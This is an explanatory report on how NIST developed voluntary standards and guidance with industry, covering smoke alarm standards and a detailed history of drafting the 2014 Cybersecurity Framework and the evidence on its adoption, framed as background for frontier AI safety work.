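# How NIST wrote standards with industry before AI, and how far the method fits frontier AI

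## What NIST is and why it works through industry

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It has no power to regulate industry, but it can bring companies together, draw on what they know, and publish guidance that they may follow or ignore. NIST worked this way on the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk first published in 2014, and it does the same when it builds example security systems with vendors under research agreements. In November 2023 it announced a broadly similar collaboration, a consortium on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). How far the older methods suit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) depends on why companies cooperated with NIST, and therefore on what kind of agency it is.

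NIST is primarily a laboratory. Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, it keeps the national standards of measurement, calibrates instruments, and determines physical constants and the properties of materials. It prepares and sells standard reference materials, which are samples whose properties NIST has measured and certified, so that a chemist can use them to check an instrument's accuracy. Its staff also advise government and industry on technical problems and publish guidance.

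Congress gave NIST $750.8 million for fiscal year 2012, according to the agency's *General Information* page. The page also calls NIST "non-regulatory", which in practice means that it cannot fine a company, license a product or order one off the market. Its test results carry no official approval either. Under a federal rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, each result applies only to the device or specimen tested, at the time of the test, and customers may not suggest that NIST endorses the manufacturer.

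Private bodies, not NIST, write most of the country's standards, through committees where manufacturers, users and researchers debate the text. The White House's Office of Management and Budget, OMB (2016), describes the system as led by the private sector, with federal contributions. Federal agency staff may debate, chair committees and vote on the same footing as other members, unless the law or their own agency forbids it.

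### Four terms and a smoke alarm

NIST's *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)* defines a standard as a set of minimum requirements for how a product should function. OMB uses a wider definition that also includes terminology, test methods and management practices. The wider definition matters in fields such as cybersecurity, where much of what people want to standardise is how an organisation behaves. UL Standards and Engagement, a private organisation, maintains UL 217, the standard for home smoke alarms. UL 217 is a voluntary standard, which means it is an agreed specification that no law compels anyone to follow, unless a regulator, a contract or a court later relies on it.

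A standards body settles its text by consensus, which OMB defines as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". OMB also requires that interested parties can take part, that no single interest dominates, that participants get proper notice and time to object, and that there is an appeals process. For UL 217, a panel of experts, manufacturers and researchers, including NIST staff, deliberates on the text.

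Writing standards this way can be slow. In 2004 NIST burned furniture in real houses and found that the average time to escape a flaming fire had dropped from 17 minutes in the 1970s tests to three. By 2008 the panel had a task group working on new tests. The revised standard took effect on 30 June 2024.

Guidance is advice that an agency publishes in its own name. It needs no panel or appeals process, so it can come out sooner than a standard. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, began recommending home smoke alarms in 1969, as it recounts in *Driving residential smoke alarm adoption (1970s)*. The first edition of UL 217, the smoke alarm standard, came out five years later.

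Guidance also leaves the work to its readers. Of the two main kinds of smoke alarm, photoelectric models were better at sensing smouldering fires and ionization models at sensing flaming ones, so NIST advised households to install both or buy a dual-sensor model. The panel later moved that work to manufacturers by writing the new standard so that every alarm has to be good at detecting both kinds of fire. NIST explained that this would end the confusion.

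A standard is of little use to a buyer who cannot tell whether the box on the shelf meets it. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that it does. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, break it into steps:

- An assessor examines the product by test, inspection or audit.
- Someone decides, on that evidence, whether the product meets the requirements.
- Someone issues an attestation. It may be the supplier's own declaration or an outside body's certificate.
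- Later surveillance checks that the attestation still holds.

Accreditation is a separate check that the assessors are competent. To test a smoke alarm, a certified laboratory burns polyurethane foam, lets more of the foam smoulder, and broils two frozen hamburgers. The alarm must sound in both foam tests but not in the hamburger test. When NIST put a group of older alarms through the new tests in 2016, none passed all three.

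### What each law made NIST do

Congress created the agency with *An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards* (1901). According to NIST (2009), the country's measurement infrastructure was worse than Britain's and Germany's, and this held American industry back. The act turned the existing Office of Standard Weights and Measures into a bureau with fourteen posts. The Bureau was to keep the standards and to test and calibrate measuring instruments. It was to serve governments, universities, firms and individuals, and charge private customers a fee. Companies were therefore the Bureau's customers, and the act gave it no power to order a manufacturer to change a product.

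In 1988 Congress renamed the agency the National Institute of Standards and Technology as part of a trade law, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act. NIST kept its measurement work, and Congress added the aim of making American industry more competitive, along with two new programmes, the Advanced Technology Program and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. The *National Institute of Standards and Technology Act* also directs NIST to help private initiatives use advanced technology and to advance research jointly with industry and universities. It authorises cooperative research arrangements, which are the legal basis for the agreements NIST now signs with vendors. As amended in 2010, the act required at least ten of the fifteen members of the committee that reviews NIST's policy and budget to come from US industry.

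In the third step, the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, Congress told all federal agencies, including NIST, to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, to consult those bodies, and to join their work where that serves the public interest. An agency may make an exception where compliance would be unlawful or impractical, but its head must explain why to OMB. The Department of Energy's summary of the law, also titled *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, describes the change as a shift from developing standards internally to being a customer for standards developed by others.

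Congress asked NIST to coordinate the standards and conformity assessment work of federal, state and local agencies with that of the private sector, to reduce duplication. But NIST does not control or oversee the agencies' standards work, according to *U.S. Standards System*, a guide for businesses.

OMB's Circular A-119 contains the working instructions. The policy is older than the 1995 Act, which turned it into law, and OMB last revised the circular in January 2016. Three of its instructions bear on how NIST operates:

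- If a private body is likely to finish a suitable standard in time, an agency should join that effort and not write its own.
- Agencies should prefer performance standards, which state the result and leave the method open. The foam test is one, since any sensor that catches the smoke will do.
- An agency that does use a government-only standard in place of a consensus one reports its reasons through NIST.

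OMB treats cases in which the government itself leads or convenes as "exceptional circumstances", which a separate 2012 White House memorandum covers. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may write its own, ask a standards body to write one, or follow the open and balanced process that such bodies use. NIST's convening belongs in cases where such a standard is missing.

### How a voluntary document gains force

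Purchasing is the most direct way to put a standard or recommendation into practice. After Hurricane Agnes in 1972, the Department of Housing and Urban Development put up 17,000 mobile homes for people who had lost theirs. Each had a smoke alarm because NIST had recommended it, although no standard for alarms existed yet. NIST reports that no fire in those homes killed anyone over the next three years and calls this proof that alarms work, but it gives no figure for similar homes without alarms. A private contract can do the same on a smaller scale. If a developer orders alarms that meet UL 217, a supplier who delivers anything else is in breach.

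Regulators and legislatures can go further and write a standard into law, usually by citing it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Connecticut's fire safety code requires alarms to comply with UL 217, according to the State of Connecticut's *General Information Notice 24-01 Unlisted Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms*. Maryland also makes the conformity assessment compulsory. According to the People's Law Library, a recognised testing laboratory must have listed and labelled the alarm as meeting UL 217.

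Some regulators also help write standards. Staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission took part in work on smoke alarm standards to reduce deaths from fire (CPSC, 2012).

A law that cites a standard is tied to the edition of a particular date. The 2019 text of the federal rule on smoke alarms in manufactured homes, reproduced in LegalFix's *Smoke alarm requirements*, still cited the edition of UL 217 dated 4 January 1999. OMB wants agencies to review such references every three to five years, but lets them keep an old edition when the new one would cost more than it is worth.

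Courts and insurers can use a standard without any new rule. Someone whose alarm failed can sue the manufacturer and offer the published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The manufacturer can offer its certificate in response, though neither document necessarily settles the case. An insurer can charge more for a building without certified alarms, or decline to cover it. Courts and insurers can use guidance as well as formal standards, but it is harder to hold a company to a vague recommendation than to a test with a pass mark.

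### The bargain

In May 2013, while NIST was drafting the Cybersecurity Framework, its staff showed industry a slide headed "Why NIST?" from its *Cybersecurity Framework Development Overview*. The first answer on the slide was that NIST is a non-regulatory agency. This matters because companies know things about their own systems that the government does not, including where those systems fail. A company that admits a weakness to a regulator may be giving it evidence for a penalty. NIST cannot impose penalties, so telling NIST about the same weakness is less risky.

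It is reasonable to assume that companies speak more freely to NIST, and Congress has given that assumption legal support. In December 2014, ten months after the framework came out, Congress amended NIST's statute to cover continuing work of this kind. Under the U.S. Code, NIST must now draw on industry expertise in reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, but it "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" particular solutions, products or designs. No federal, state, tribal or local agency may use what companies share with NIST for this purpose to regulate them. A companion section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *No regulatory authority*, specifies that the law gives no agency any new regulatory power.

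This protection leaves existing duties to report to regulators in place, and it covers only what a company tells NIST for the work on critical infrastructure. When NIST investigates why a public building failed, another section of the U.S. Code bars anyone from using any part of its report in a suit for damages.

The drawback of this approach is that companies can ignore what NIST recommends. Smoke alarms are an example of how much that can matter. Between 1975 and 2000, the share of American homes with an alarm rose from 10% to at least 92%, and NIST gives much of the credit to its own research and persistence. Miller, LaTourrette and colleagues (2022), in *The National Institute of Standards and Technology's Impact on Fire Safety Standards*, a RAND study that NIST paid for, agree that the research was critical in turning alarms from a novelty into standard practice. But they attribute the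 growth in use since the mid-1970s largely to state and local ordinances that required alarms. They could not determine how much of the benefit was due to NIST.

They also tested whether later revisions of the standard helped, and found that states that adopted newer codes did not have significantly fewer fires, injuries or deaths. This is weak evidence against the revisions, because the data began in 2003, when 95% of households already had an alarm and most of the gain had probably been made. The result still shows how hard it is to credit a good outcome to a particular document, even with decades of fire statistics.

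The ordinances also complicate the first half of the bargain. The 2014 law stops regulators from using what companies tell NIST, but not from adopting the finished document. A company that helps draft voluntary guidance may therefore be drafting a rule that will later bind it. This gives the company good reason to take part, but also a reason to argue for loose wording. In a private standards body, a balance requirement is meant to keep any one interest from dominating. When NIST drafts the guidance itself, its staff have to prevent this, even though they have no authority over the companies and still need their help.

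## How the Cybersecurity Framework was drafted in a year

NIST got the job of writing the Cybersecurity Framework after Congress failed to pass a law on the same subject. In 2012 the Senate debated the Cybersecurity Act, a bill to protect critical infrastructure, meaning the power plants, water systems, banks and telephone networks that a country cannot do without. Under the original bill, government and industry would have drafted security practices together, and these would have become mandatory after a set period. Business groups objected to more regulation. Joseph Lieberman, the senator in charge of the bill, could not find the 60 votes needed to end debate, so he and his co-sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered partial immunity from lawsuits to companies that signed up. Lieberman called the change "a big step" in the floor debate, which is reproduced in the Congressional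 Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012).

It did not win over the opponents. Next TV's *Senate Votes to Consider Cybersecurity Act of 2012* reported that regulators could still have turned the voluntary standards into enforceable rules, and Republicans argued that this left nothing voluntary about them. SC Media's *Cyber security bill struck down in Senate, likely dead* reported that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, feared the burden on companies. Dianne Feinstein, another sponsor, told the Senate that she had asked the Chamber for better wording on immunity but never received any.

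On 2 August 2012 the motion to end debate failed with 52 votes for and 46 against, according to the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012). By the time the sponsors tried again in November, a virus had erased 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and attackers had disrupted the websites of large American banks for weeks. The second attempt got 51 votes, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*.

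President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot change the law, so he could not offer immunity from lawsuits, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) points out. The order chose NIST to coordinate an industry-led framework, which none of the major bills of the previous four years had proposed, the Congressional Research Service found. The 2012 bill would have given the coordinating role to a council under the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 420* (2012).

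The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 13636* (2013), set these main design criteria:

- The framework had to use voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices "to the fullest extent possible".
- It had to be flexible, cost-effective and "performance-based", stating results and not methods.
- It had to work across industries and favour no particular technology.
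- It had to include guidance for measuring how well an organisation was putting it into practice.
- It had to include methods for limiting harm to business confidentiality, privacy and civil liberties.

NIST had 240 days to publish a preliminary version of the framework and one year to publish the final one. It struggled most with measurement and privacy, because the order required it to rely on existing practice and there was little in either area.

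The order also required agencies that already regulated infrastructure to tell the president, within 90 days of the preliminary version, whether they had clear authority to base requirements on the framework. If their existing rules were too weak, they had to propose action within 90 days of the final version. A company's regulator would therefore read the framework whether or not the company had helped to write it.

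### Asking before drafting

On 26 February, two weeks after the order, NIST published a request for information (RFI), a notice in which an agency asks the public questions before it starts drafting. It asked 33 questions, including how organisations managed cyber risk, which standards they used, what they had to report to regulators and which practices were hardest to carry out. Answers were due on 8 April. NIST says they came from individuals, large corporations and trade associations, and ranged from a few sentences to more than 100 pages.

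NIST's *Initial Analysis of Cybersecurity Framework RFI Responses* (2013) describes how staff made the responses usable. They read each response, matched its passages to the questions and tagged the key terms. Industries used different words for the same thing, so staff merged "security requirement", "security measure" and "security control" into one term. Then they counted how many of 243 responses raised each theme.

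Most responses, 197 or 81%, discussed risk management. NIST summed up this theme as a preference for letting each organisation work from its own risks rather than making them all comply with the same list. Three quarters of responses discussed the need to understand threats, and two thirds discussed the involvement of senior managers. Only 87 responses discussed flexibility and 81 the reuse of existing standards, but NIST still made both governing principles of the framework, since the executive order had already required them.

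The counts also measured mentions rather than support. For example, one response that NIST quoted under flexibility warned that too flexible a framework may leave some critical infrastructure without adequate protection.

NIST labelled seven themes "initial gaps", meaning that the responses did not contain enough to meet the order's goals. Metrics and privacy were among them, although 144 responses discussed metrics and 127 discussed privacy. One commenter had remarked that best practices may be neither good nor best, "just frequently repeated", and NIST listed "industry best practices" as a gap too.

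### Five workshops and four drafts

The first workshop took place at the Department of Commerce in Washington on 3 April, before the RFI had closed. In his speech, published as NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Workshop*, NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, promised to "lead by following" and not to tell companies how to build products or run their businesses. He argued that the framework would be useful only if it was industry's own work. NIST wanted ideas and responses to the RFI, and Gallagher did not try to get agreement on anything that day.

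NIST planned three more workshops (Venable, *NIST Holds Three-Day, Stakeholder-Driven Workshop on Executive Order Cybersecurity Framework Development*, 2013) and later added a fifth. Chemical Facility Security News (2013), an outside observer, called the timetable very aggressive for any federal agency, and more so for one with no regulatory experience.

The Pittsburgh workshop, on 29–31 May, started from the RFI analysis. The closing slides, NIST's *2nd Cybersecurity Framework Workshop* (2013), grouped cyber risk management under six verbs: understand, prevent, detect, respond, recover and improve. Participants wanted a modular document that would not conflict with existing regulation, but they had not identified which basic practices every organisation should follow. In NIST's *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2013), the first of four progress reports with nearly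 identical titles, staff were still asking for information on those practices, privacy, metrics and how to trace dependence on suppliers.

NIST posted an outline at the end of June, and participants filled it in at the San Diego workshop of 10–12 July. According to the agenda, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Workshop* (2013), NIST divided them into eight groups. For a day and a half, all the groups worked on the same table of security activities, proposing entries and naming existing standards for each. They spent most of the remaining time on how to grade an organisation's progress. Between these sessions, people could choose one on a special subject such as privacy, small business or the involvement of executives. Facilitators reported back to everyone at the end.

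After San Diego, NIST changed the verbs again. The outline had five, beginning with "know" and "prevent", which NIST replaced with "identify" and "protect". The five headings then stayed Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover through version 1.0. NIST's July *Update* (2013) attributes the change to participants but gives no reason for it, though "prevent" does imply more than a security programme can deliver.

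Some people at the San Diego workshop doubted the exercise. WeLiveSecurity's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework rolls on amid murmurs of regulation* (2013), a post on a security vendor's blog, reported that many participants said companies already had plenty of published security advice. The post asked why executives who had ignored that advice would act on a new framework, and whether it would take fines to make them act. NIST could not settle that question in a workshop because it had no power to impose fines.

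On 28 August NIST published a discussion draft, the first version in full prose. Alston & Bird's *NIST Releases Discussion Draft of Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013) quotes its purpose as giving organisations a common language for describing their present security, the security they wanted and the steps between. The Dallas workshop examined this draft in detail on 11–13 September, days after newspapers had reported that the National Security Agency had weakened a NIST cryptographic standard. Participants asked NIST to phrase the table's entries as outcomes. For example, the July outline's instruction "Inventory hardware assets" became "Physical devices and systems within the organization are inventoried" in Version 1.0, which lets a company choose how to achieve it.

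The order's 240-day deadline for the preliminary version was 10 October. NIST published it on 22 October, in a month that began with a 16-day federal government shutdown. *Request for Comments on the Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework* (2013), published in the Federal Register on 29 October, opened a 45-day comment period. Commenters had to use a template, and NIST posted their comments unredacted. The fifth workshop, in Raleigh on 14–15 November, also dealt with the preliminary version. Comments closed on 13 December, and NIST published version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly one year after the order.

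### How many people took part

NIST's current participation figures are hard to match with its documents from the time. Its online *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* lists more than 270 responses to the RFI. The May 2013 analysis covers 243, which NIST rounded down to "more than 200" in a press release (2013) that month. Staff left spam and sales material out of the analysis, which may explain the difference. Late responses may also account for some of it.

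The history page also reports over 200 comments on the preliminary version, but that figure refers to submissions. NIST's *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) reports 202 submissions containing nearly 2,500 separate comments.

The page's largest figure, 15,000 comments over the whole year, must be a count of individual points. If 2,500 came from the last round, the other 12,500 came from RFI responses, workshop remarks and emails. If all of those had come from the RFI, each of the 243 responses would have contained about 50, which is believable for a 100-page response but not for one of a few sentences. NIST has not broken down the total.

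The page's figure of 3,000 workshop attendees has a similar problem. It averages 600 for each of the five workshops, but Chemical Facility Security News, relying on press reports, put attendance at Pittsburgh at a couple of hundred. NIST webcast the workshops and may have counted online viewers. It probably also counted people once for each workshop they attended. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework* (2014), the official notice of publication, confirms the workshop dates and the length of the comment period but gives no attendance figures. The safest numbers are the 243 responses that staff analysed at the start and the 202 submissions at the end.

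### What version 1.0 contains

The Core, one of the framework's three parts, is the table that participants filled in. Its main headings are the five functions, which are divided into 22 categories and then into 98 subcategories. Each subcategory is a one-line outcome, listed beside informative references to passages in existing standards that explain how to achieve it. The framework itself contains almost no technical instructions.

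A Profile is an organisation's selection from the Core. An organisation makes one Profile to describe where it is today and another to describe where it wants to be. The four Tiers describe how an organisation handles cyber risk in general, running from Partial through Risk Informed and Repeatable to Adaptive. An organisation at the Partial Tier deals with problems as they come up, while one at the Adaptive Tier keeps changing its practices in response to past incidents and new threats.

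Take a water utility that supplies a mid-sized town. The utility is invented, but the framework entries are real. A manager opens the Core at the function Identify, goes to the category Asset Management and finds the subcategory numbered ID.AM-1, the line about having an inventory of physical devices. It makes sense to begin there, since nobody can protect a pump controller they do not know about. The informative references for ID.AM-1 point to six documents, and three of them show how the advice differs:

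- NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls written for federal agencies, asks for an inventory that matches what is really installed, in enough detail to track each component. The organisation decides how often to review it.
- ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, adds that every asset should have an owner.
- ISA 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, includes a requirement that the control system itself can report which components it contains.

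The manager does not have to follow all six. Commenters on the preliminary version had asked NIST to make clear that the references were only examples. Price may influence the choice, because SP 800-53 is free and the ISO and ISA standards are not.

The manager then writes down what the utility does now and what it should do. Version 1.0 has no template for this, so the result might look like the following table.

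| Part of ID.AM-1 | Current Profile | Target Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Office computers | A spreadsheet that staff last checked 14 months ago | A list with a named owner for each machine, which staff check every quarter |
| Pump and valve controllers | No list; one contractor knows where they are | A list with model, location and software version, which staff check on site visits twice a year |
| Unknown devices on the network | Nobody looks for them | Automatic alerts in the office, checks by hand at the pump stations |

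The difference between the two columns is the work to be done. Someone has to visit every pump station and write down what is there, and the utility needs software to monitor the office network. The manager estimates the cost, does the same for the other subcategories that matter and decides what to do first. If remote access to the pumps is a bigger danger than an old spreadsheet, the inventory can wait until next year. The framework permits this because it sets no minimum target. No one outside the utility has to see either Profile.

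The target in the table does not include automatic checks at the pump stations, for good reason. One RFI response noted that control systems in sectors such as water stay in service for 15 to 30 years. Another warned that monitoring tools made for offices may not suit industrial equipment. A framework that required automatic inventories everywhere would have been wrong for this utility.

### The privacy appendix

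The order required NIST to include a method for protecting privacy and to build the framework from existing practice as far as possible. These instructions were hard to reconcile because companies had few shared practices for protecting personal data while defending a network. Security work can expose that data, for example when a company scans staff email for malicious attachments and somebody ends up reading the email.

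Participants in San Diego agreed that privacy was still a gap. NIST filled it in the August draft with an appendix that drew on the Fair Information Practice Principles, long-established rules such as collecting no more personal data than necessary. Stewart Baker, a lawyer at Steptoe & Johnson, noticed that "should" appeared in practically every sentence of the appendix and nowhere else in the draft. He thought NIST was writing detailed rules for personal data and calling them a methodology, and he expected a regulatory disaster.

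NIST removed the "should" wording in October and added a paragraph on flexibility, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework*, which still judged the document a net loss for security. Pearson's *What privacy professionals should know about the NIST Cybersecurity Framework* warned that companies would find it hard to apply the privacy appendix to their security work alone, so the text could turn into a general standard for handling personal data. Companies also feared that the appendix would increase their liability after a data breach, according to *Privacy appendix dropped from NIST framework*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

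IAPP's *Why privacy pros should embrace NIST's final Cybersecurity Framework* reports that other readers welcomed the appendix. But some of its critics also cared about privacy. Fred Cate, a law professor writing for a policy centre at the law firm Hunton & Williams, thought the appendix was unlikely to advance either privacy or security, according to Hunton's *Fred Cate, Centre Submits Comments NIST Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework*.

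Industry sent proposed wording this time, which the Chamber of Commerce had not done for Feinstein in 2012. Harriet Pearson, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, spoke at the Raleigh workshop about informal talks the firm had convened on the subject, according to Hogan Lovells. On 5 December she submitted a complete replacement for the appendix. *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework Comments* (Pearson, 2013) attributes the replacement to discussions among representatives of the car, communications, finance, government contracting and technology industries.

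The replacement was much narrower. It applied only to a company's security work, and only to personal information that the law already protects or that the company chooses to include. It left out the Fair Information Practice Principles, on the ground that the private sector had no agreed standard for applying them to cybersecurity. NIST's text recommended practices such as collecting less data, while the industry text mostly called for processes, such as one for reviewing how a company's network monitoring affects privacy.

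Participants in Raleigh had not agreed on this. NIST's December *Update* (2013) describes the main disagreement as whether the text should aim at better privacy or stay close to what companies already did. On 15 January NIST announced that the appendix had not attracted enough support and that it would use the industry's alternative. Many commenters had asked NIST to build privacy fully into the Core, but NIST put the new text in the chapter on how to use the framework.

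So industry won. Many comments objected that the appendix did not reflect consensus practice in the private sector. That reason matters for any later use of the method, because it lets companies keep a subject out of the document if they have no shared practice on it. The objection had a firm basis in the order, which Pearson's letter quoted. It was also practical, since guidance can't protect privacy if companies refuse to use it.

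The timing also helped. NIST had two months between the end of the comment period and its deadline, and the industry group had given it a finished text. Unlike private standards bodies, which have to offer a vote and an appeal, NIST offered neither. It decided for itself how much support was enough, and it reported that "many" commenters held a view without saying how many.

### Grades and the meaning of "adoption"

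The dispute over measurement was quieter. In June, NIST intended the framework to let an organisation express how mature its practices were. The July outline did this with a grid of three levels for every function, category and subcategory, with separate descriptions for senior executives, business managers and operations managers. In San Diego, NIST showed an example row for an inventory of hardware and software. Level one was an ad hoc tracking process, level two was a formal process with periodic checks, and level three was automated real-time tracking.

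An outsider could have learned a good deal from a grid like this. But it would also have put the water utility with its 25-year-old controllers at level two permanently, however sensible its reasons. Some RFI responses had recommended maturity models, and the electricity industry already had one. But in San Diego, participants objected that the levels would not fit the structure of many organisations, particularly small businesses, where the executive and the operations manager may be the same person. By the Dallas workshop, NIST was using the word "Tiers".

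In version 1.0 a Tier describes an organisation's overall approach to risk, and the text states that Tiers are not maturity levels. This version also dropped the row-by-row grades. The changes suited companies that did not want a scorecard that a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer could use against them. The order had called for guidance on measuring performance, and the Tiers meet that requirement only loosely, because two honest managers at the same utility could choose different ones.

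Officials then had to decide who was using the framework. The order required agencies to report each year on how far the most critical operators were participating in a programme to support adoption. In Raleigh, several participants asked what "adoption" meant and whether anyone would check it. Under the definition that came out of the discussion, an organisation adopts the framework when it uses it as a key part of its systematic process for identifying, assessing, prioritising or communicating cyber risks. A company could meet this definition by using the framework to list its risks, even if it fixed none of them. Commenters still proposed alternatives, and by January NIST had concluded there was no consensus on putting the definition into the framework.

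### What NIST left for later

NIST published a Roadmap alongside version 1.0. It covered subjects where companies needed more than existing standards and practices could give them, as NIST's *Update on the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) explains. The Congressional Research Service lists nine:

- authentication, or proving that users and devices are who they claim to be
- automated sharing of the technical signs of an attack
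- conformity assessment
- the cybersecurity workforce
- data analytics
- alignment with the security rules for federal agencies
- international aspects
- supply-chain risk
- technical standards for privacy

Supply chains, for example, ended up on this list because companies agreed that the problem was serious but had no common way of dealing with it that NIST could write down. Of the 243 responses to the RFI, 139 discussed dependence on other organisations, and one respondent complained that suppliers of industrial control equipment did not sell products that were secure by design. In June, NIST asked for better methods of analysing such dependencies.

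Because NIST left out conformity assessment, a company could not get a certificate for following the framework, and a customer could not ask for one. Unlike the smoke alarm standard, which has a test with a pass mark, the framework left each organisation to judge itself.

Metrics were not on the list. NIST had called them a gap in May 2013 and was still asking for outcome measures in June, so their absence cannot mean that someone had solved the problem. Neither the framework nor the Roadmap offered a way to tell whether an organisation that improved its Profile then suffered fewer or less harmful attacks.

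In January 2014, NIST also planned to act as convener only until a non-government organisation could take over the framework. That did not happen, and NIST published the 2018 and 2024 revisions itself.

### Who could afford to come

NIST made some effort to keep the process open by holding workshops around the country, webcasting them and taking comments by email. According to the June progress report, participants at the Pittsburgh workshop represented infrastructure operators, industry associations, standards bodies, individual companies and government agencies. The list does not include consumer or privacy groups, and a month later participants in San Diego told NIST to seek out the privacy community.

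Full participation took a lot of time. Three of the workshops lasted three days each and were held in different cities within four months. In the IAPP's article on the final framework, one participant recalled weekly conference calls between the workshops. A trade association can assign a staff member to this work. Chemical Facility Security News had to wait for the recording of the Pittsburgh presentations because its writer could not take time off work even to watch them live. People who watched from home saw the presentations but not the small groups where the drafting took place.

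Attending the workshops could influence the framework, though this is hard to prove in a given case. The same author worried in June that NIST would leave out industrial control systems, which the order's instructions for the framework did not mention. The Automation Federation, a body for automation professionals, sent representatives to Dallas, according to WaterWorld's *U.S. Cybersecurity Framework development underway in NIST workshops* (2013). Version 1.0 cites the ISA 62443 standards for control systems throughout the Core. However, RFI responses had already named those standards in the spring, so NIST may have been ready to include them anyway.

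Sessions in San Diego and Raleigh focused on small organisations, which got some of what they needed. Participants agreed that the framework should not impose costly burdens on small businesses, and NIST dropped the grid of levels. Large companies also wanted a flexible document, so it is difficult to tell whose views influenced NIST. NIST's analysis of the RFI counts how often a theme came up but does not show what kinds of organisation raised it.

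Flexibility also creates work for a small organisation, where someone has to choose the references, write the two Profiles and decide which gaps matter. Participants in Raleigh pointed out that many smaller organisations had no formal way of managing risk, for cyberattacks or anything else. Our water utility had a manager who could do the work, but a village waterworks with three employees might have been better off with a short list of instructions.

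## Whether the Cybersecurity Framework was used and whether it helped

The Cybersecurity Framework could reduce the harm from cyberattacks only if organisations used it and changed their practices as a result, and if those changes stopped attacks or limited the damage. Evidence of use doesn't show that the other two conditions were met, because a power company can match its existing practices to the framework's table without changing any of them.

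### Who used it

NIST began asking users about their experience in August 2014, six months after publishing the framework, with another request for information and then a workshop in Tampa. In its December 2014 review, NIST reported that many major infrastructure organisations knew of the framework, though awareness varied widely between industries. Many users found it helpful for explaining cyber risk to their executives, and some used it to tell suppliers what they expected.

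The Tiers were the least-used part, probably because they describe a whole organisation rather than a particular practice. Companies had objected to more detailed grades during drafting, and many now wanted guidance on the looser ones NIST gave them. Few companies seemed to be tailoring Profiles either. NIST heard only from people who replied or came to Tampa, so it could not estimate how many organisations used the framework.

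Congress gave that question to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. GAO looked at the nine agencies that each oversee one or more of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water and the Treasury for finance. In February 2018, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported that 12 sectors had guidance on using the framework, but none of the nine agencies had measured whether anyone used it. Officials gave four reasons why organisations might not adopt it: too little money or staff, too little expertise, conflicting rules, and more urgent priorities.

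For a second report with the same main title, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), GAO interviewed 12 organisations from six sectors. All 12 used the framework at least in part and said it had helped them, for example to identify risks. But GAO had selected them, and 12 is too few to estimate how common use was. By the third report, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), agencies had measured adoption in three sectors, taken first steps towards measuring it in four, and not started in the other nine.

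The agencies measured very different things. The table's first three rows are the sectors GAO counted as measured in 2022. The hospital figure comes from GAO's later follow-up, and the other figures come from the 2022 report.

| Sector | What the agency looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | Contracts with a clause requiring another NIST document, SP 800-171 | About 95% had the clause in June 2020 |
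| Federal government | Risk reports from 96 agencies | 71 were at risk or high risk in May 2018 |
| Water | 264 utilities eligible for voluntary assessments | 146 had adopted the framework by October 2021 |
| Energy | A poll sent to 145 experts at 77 companies | 71% of those who replied used the framework, most of them alongside the Department of Energy's own model for assessing security |
| Information technology | A survey answered by 100 small and medium-sized businesses in 2019 | 63 used the framework, alone or with others |
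| Transport | A survey with 857 responses in 2021 | Officials were still analysing it when GAO reported |
| Food and agriculture | A request to about 350 representatives | Too few replied |
| Hospitals | An outside survey, reported in 2023 | Respondents had adopted 70.7% of the framework |

The defence figure is the highest and perhaps the least informative. It counts contracts that required a company to follow SP 800-171, whose requirements the Department of Defense had matched to the framework, but it does not show whether the company complied. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that the department did not always track compliance consistently. The federal figure does describe what agencies did, but it shows poor adoption, since their ratings were low partly because they had not adopted parts of the framework.

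Most organisations that answered the surveys seem to have used the framework in some way. The true share is probably lower, because a company that has never opened the framework has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. NIST's count of 1.6 million downloads by October 2021 does not help estimate that share, since one person can download a file several times and never read it.

Later attempts ran into the same difficulty. In January 2025 the Department of Agriculture concluded that it did not know how far food companies had adopted the framework or whether they had improved, partly because the companies were unwilling to share the information. GAO still marked its 2020 recommendation to the department as implemented, reasoning that the department now better understood the limits of its data. The Treasury pointed out that it could not compel financial companies to answer, and GAO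 still listed its recommendation to the Treasury as open in February 2026. Companies had helped write the framework because it was voluntary, which also meant that they did not have to report whether they used it.

### What users changed

EPA has the best-known evidence that practices improved. It offered water utilities a voluntary technical assessment, a plan of action and two follow-up assessments. At the first assessment, utilities reported doing 38% of the activities on a list EPA had based on the framework. After the second follow-up, they reported doing 50%. GAO describes this as an increase of about 32%, which is correct relative to the starting figure. The rise was 12 percentage points, and the average utility still lacked half of the recommended protections.

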